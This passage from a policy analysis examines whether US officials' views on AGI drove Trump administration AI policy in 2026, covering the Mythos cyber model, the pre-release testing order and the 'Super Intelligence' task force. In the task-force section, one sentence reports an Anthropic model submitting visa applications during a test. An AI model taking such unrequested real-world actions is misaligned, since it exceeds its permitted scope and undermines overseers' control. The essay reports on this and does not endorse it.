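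This does not show that Sacks expected AGI soon, and there is a little evidence that he expected slow progress. All-In Predictions' *E124* (2025), a machine-made record of forecasts from his podcast, attributes to him an April 2023 remark that start-ups were still years from replacing whole teams with AI. That resembles his 2025 argument about jobs, but an automatic record may attribute a remark to the wrong speaker, and "years" could mean a few years or decades.

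The day after Trump named him, Sacks praised Andreessen for explaining "the dystopian path we were on with AI", according to RealClearMarkets' *The Return of a Sober, Positive View of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He meant Biden's regulation of the industry, and in August 2025 he again described the likely dystopia as one of state and corporate control. He clearly had that fear before GPT-5 came out, but his confidence that a takeoff was not coming is harder to find before then.

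Vance's view of who gains from regulation was also consistent. At a Senate hearing in July 2024 he said he worried that concern about AI was leading to rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents", and he repeated the suspicion in Paris. Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024) describes the public argument over Krishnan's appointment. That argument was about immigration, so it is little evidence of what he thought of AGI.

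Trump also did not give scepticism about AGI as a reason for choosing Sacks. In his *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* (2024), he talked about American leadership, free speech and the bias of big technology companies. He also gave a job outside AI policy to Elon Musk, who had called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI and had supported a California bill to regulate it. The advisers' earlier statements support a version of the beliefs account in which Trump chose people who already distrusted regulation, but give much less support to one in which he chose people who already thought AGI was far away.

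## What happened in 2026, after Mythos and the departure of leading sceptics

In 2026 the advisers and the evidence changed while the president and the party in power stayed the same. David Sacks stopped being AI czar in March, an Anthropic model called Mythos alarmed the government in April, and Sriram Krishnan left at the end of June. The year is therefore an imperfect test of whether officials' expectations of AGI drive policy.

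| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 26 | Sacks says his time as czar is up; he becomes co-chair of the president's science council, PCAST |
| April | Anthropic gives a small group of companies access to Mythos |
| Early May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give the government early access to their models |
| May 21 | Trump pulls an order on testing frontier models on the day he was due to sign it |
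| June 2 | Trump signs a milder version |
| End of June | Krishnan leaves |
| Mid-September | Trump calls fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" |
| September 29 | Trump orders agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| October 15 | The task force holds its first meeting |
| November 20 | Trump says he and Xi Jinping have agreed on "joint guardrails" |

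### A model that was good at breaking in

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider read private files or take over the computer. Mythos could find such flaws in real software and work out how to exploit them with little human help. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found flaws that experts had missed for decades.

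Attackers and defenders can use the same skill, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release and gave it to selected technology companies and banks, which could then repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Platformer reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main electronic spying agency, used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products.

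Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response. He warned that criminals or foreign governments could use AI to attack American banks at scale. In May he said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they fixed their software, and would then turn to smaller ones. He was confident of a "smooth transition" to the new capabilities, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He would probably have been less confident if he had expected AI to start rapidly improving itself.

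The government treated similar models differently. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos, partly for security reasons and partly, it said, because Anthropic might not have enough compute left to serve the government. Anthropic denied that. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) notes that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British government, yet officials examined OpenAI's plans for wider access less closely.

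The difference suggests that danger was not their only concern. The administration was already fighting with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply-chain risk" in February because the company would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By May one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models, while another was trying to give more agencies access to Mythos.

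### Model reviews return

In early May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI said they would let CAISI examine their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements with it in 2024, under its old name. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that Trump was quietly reviving an idea his officials had mocked. The change of tone was striking, but the government had never closed CAISI, and the new agreements were as voluntary as the old ones.

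Officials also began to discuss a formal review of new models. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), published on May 12, described a month of back-and-forth over how to regulate releases, after the White House had denounced such regulation for more than a year. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". But Wiles had reportedly worked behind the scenes for some oversight of AI companies, so she may have wanted reviews without licences.

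Part of the argument was about which agency would lead the tests. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep doing so, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. These agencies had a reasonable case, because CAISI's experts do not necessarily see classified information or have the NSA's skill in hacking. The Information lists turf battles, along with staff turnover and clashing views, among the things that disrupted the administration's plans for light regulation. An official fighting for control of the tests may have had no particular view of AGI.

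### The order Trump pulled

The draft order would have let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. On May 21, Trump postponed the order indefinitely while executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. He told reporters he disliked "certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

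Sacks had telephoned Trump that day. Earlier in the week, Sacks had attended official briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. But according to Politico, which Kahn cites, he told Trump on the call that voluntary vetting would work like a licence in practice and slow down new models, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made similar calls. Musk did not object to every kind of government review, since his company had agreed to early testing about two weeks before.

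None of these reported arguments depends on when AGI will arrive. Sacks worried about what governments do with a power once they have it, a fear he had expressed before taking office. He could have made the same call if he had expected AGI in 2027.

Trump signed a new version of the order twelve days after pulling the first. In between, many people thought the order had been abandoned. Mowshowitz's *AI #170* described it as probably cancelled, except for work on protecting critical infrastructure.

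### What Trump signed on June 2

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains how the review works. Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified benchmark for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies, in consultation with officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days. After that, the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it chooses with the government, before releasing it more widely.

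Companies can refuse to take part, and nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But Levi and colleagues point out that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other companies' models. The bar on licensing limits only how officials may interpret this order, and a later president could sign a different one, as Sacks had warned.

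Biden's order used compute to decide which models the government needed to know about. Trump's order uses skill at cyberattacks, which is a better measure if the main worry is hacking, since a large model might be poor at it and a smaller one very good. But a government preparing for AGI would want to test for much more than hacking. The tests are secret, which makes it harder for developers to train models to do well on them. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, complained that the secrecy would leave researchers without security clearances unable to tell whether the order covered the models they were building.

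The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, where companies and agencies would check reported software flaws and decide which to fix first. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren argues that the aim was to give defenders a head start. He doubts a head start will be enough, because finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, and many schools and water companies struggle to install the repairs. He suggests that the Treasury got the job because the administration had cut so many cybersecurity staff elsewhere. If so, Bessent is prominent partly because his department still had people to do the work.

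Ferren says the window was cut from 90 days to 30 for fear that a longer wait would weaken American companies in competition with China. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* gave Sacks much of the credit, saying he secured the shorter window, kept the reviews voluntary when others wanted to make them compulsory, and got agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the ban on licensing. But the policy analyst Neil Chilson noted that the leaked May draft had contained a similar ban, so Sacks did not win it after Trump pulled that draft.

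Ball thought the two versions were almost the same, and called the result a significant loss for Sacks's side. The government did end up with a testing system it had lacked in April. But Sacks got a version that companies could follow without much delay to their releases, and he publicly defended it. Bessent and Cairncross, who worked on cyber defence, gained formal roles in the new system. The result looks like a compromise between people who wanted protection from hackers and people who feared regulation, and neither group had to change its mind about AGI.

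### Trump's remarks about catastrophe

Trump's position shifted. On May 15, six days before he pulled the order, he told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026). When they asked which guardrails, he replied, "guardrails that we talk about all the time."

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown and accept independent audits. Trump responded with a series of posts in which he called fears of a threat to humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart, (High IQ) President", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). He also said that restrictions on American companies would only help China. On September 21 he mocked people who had said "We'll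 all be dead" and insisted that robots would not attack humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

Three days later, before talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But at the talks, the two governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

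Trump's position was just as unclear in November. At the summit in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent gave one specific example, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

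Trump consistently opposed binding rules that might slow American companies, usually citing competition with China. His comments about a "hoax" were about the danger of AI, not how soon it would advance. His willingness to talk about guardrails does not show that he expects superintelligence soon, because governments also agree on rules for technologies that have barely changed in decades.

### Why the new name is weak evidence

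On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, found no other consultation in the order.

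Agencies now have to call AI "Super Intelligence", but its legal definition has not changed. US law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. That includes email spam filters, so the new name also applies to software that nobody thinks is cleverer than a person. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress and say whether it should replace the current one. A definition limited to systems beyond human ability would be much better evidence of what officials expect than the new name.

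Trump would probably have liked the new name whether or not he expected superintelligence. He had already renamed a gulf and a lake, and his explanation was about how the old word sounded. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, the former intelligence official Steven Cash (2026) worried that Trump had adopted the technology elite's idea of AI as an emerging intelligence that may stand above human beings. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation, by contrast, argued that neither the White House nor China's leaders believe in superintelligence as the heads of AI companies do. It based this on the administration's publications and its treatment of Anthropic, which are better evidence than a name.

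The new vocabulary also makes Trump's later remarks harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he told the Shenzhen summit that "SI" had harmful elements that needed careful management. The article explains "SI" as superintelligence, but under his own order it means any AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from another of his remarks, "It may be too super." He could have been worrying about machines beyond human control or playing on the name he had chosen.

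### The accord and the task force

Six technology executives signed the renaming document that Trump posted online, including Amodei, whom Trump had attacked two weeks earlier. In September AI chief executives also signed a voluntary accord with Trump, which he called "morally binding". The government cannot enforce a moral duty, so the accord was consistent with his refusal in June to create a licensing system.

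Five days after the renaming order, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose members have different records on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Ferguson had chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Kupor had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm where Krishnan had also worked. Michael is an undersecretary at the Pentagon, which was still using Anthropic's models after labelling the company a risk. Bessent, who had led the response to Mythos, and Vice President JD Vance are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in 2025, and opponents of the May order had reportedly tried to get his staff to raise objections with Trump. Fortune reported that Trump said the group would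 consult religious organisations and consumers as well as AI companies.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15, which gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but that week its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of problems, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of security breaches and other incidents. Clayton and Cairncross are to run a working group on the accord.

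The task force also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. If those advisers are PCAST, Sacks will be involved as co-chair. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic goes beyond the June order and could include AI that escapes human control, one of the dangers the Biden administration told its testing office to examine. It could also mean only that a company should be accountable for what its models do on other people's websites.

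People outside government are still arguing about what the group is for. In early December, Frances Townsend, George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, wrote in *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (RealClearPolitics, 2026) that the group had a chance to strengthen national security.

### Whether officials changed their timelines

There is little sign that officials' expectations of AGI changed after Mythos and the sceptics' departure. No official quoted in the accounts of the May and June orders mentioned AGI or gave a date for it. Bessent, who shaped the response more than almost anyone, talked mainly about banks and software repairs. He came closest to discussing a takeoff in May, when he named two risks that Trump and Xi ought to discuss. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (QOSHE, 2026), an opinion article, gives them as weaponization and "runaway AI". "Runaway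 AI" might mean AI that improves itself faster than people can follow, or simply an agent that does things nobody asked for. Even if he meant the first, we would not know when he expected it.

By contrast, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned on November 16 that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI with goals at odds with human ones and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. Trump's remarks about guardrails four days later were less specific.

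The design of the June order also suggests that officials had a present danger in mind. A takeoff would begin inside a company, when its researchers used an unreleased model to build a better one. The order's review applies when a developer prepares to share a model with outsiders, and it tests for skill at cyberattacks. It could therefore miss a model that was speeding up AI research, unless it was also good at hacking. Officials who had come to expect a takeoff would probably have wanted to know what companies were doing with their models before release.

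The best argument that officials changed their minds is that after Mythos they had a reason to. Those who had dismissed warnings about AI as hype had now seen a model outdo human experts at a difficult job, and should have taken forecasts of AGI a little more seriously. Some may have done so privately. Platformer went further, writing that a growing number of federal agencies had joined what Sacks had called the doomer industrial complex. But officials can worry about hackers without expecting AGI, and Sacks himself supported the June order once it met his conditions.

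### What 2026 does to the four accounts

The departures are limited evidence about why policy changed. Krishnan was still a senior adviser when Trump signed the June order, so his exit cannot have caused it. Sacks had given up his post before Mythos came out, but he could still attend briefings and telephone the president. Losing the title probably reduced his influence, because officials spent weeks negotiating a draft that he had to stop at the last minute. But he kept far more influence than we would expect if it depended on holding office.

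Under the beliefs account, a jump in AI's abilities should have led to both more testing and stricter chip controls. Testing increased within weeks. But the government kept allowing H200 chip sales to China, and its tighter November rule on rented chips followed a scandal at Nvidia. If Mythos had convinced officials that AGI was close, they would probably have reconsidered the chip sales sooner. A looser version of the account fits these events better: officials changed their view of what AI could already do, and changed the policy that dealt with that particular danger.

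The interests account predicted mild rules that the leading companies could accept, and the June order fits that description. But the companies were divided over the 90-day version, which Anthropic and OpenAI were ready to accept and Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against. Calls from powerful businessmen explain why Trump pulled that version better than why he signed an order twelve days later.

Trump's own preferences help explain both decisions. He was reluctant to burden American companies, and he signed once the waiting time was shorter. He was also under pressure from his supporters. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had signed a letter asking him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% favoured testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that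 threatened national security. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its questions may have encouraged those answers, but Kahn reports that other polls also found most Republicans worried about AI. This pressure helps explain why Trump acted at all, though many of the people applying it wanted something much stronger than what he signed.

The continuity account also fits these events fairly well. Levi and colleagues compare the June framework to the voluntary commitments on safety testing that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, and a Democratic president would probably have responded to Mythos too. Trump's system is formally weaker than Biden's because it did not restore the duty to report on the largest models, but the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. Biden's order did not give the government that much control over any model.
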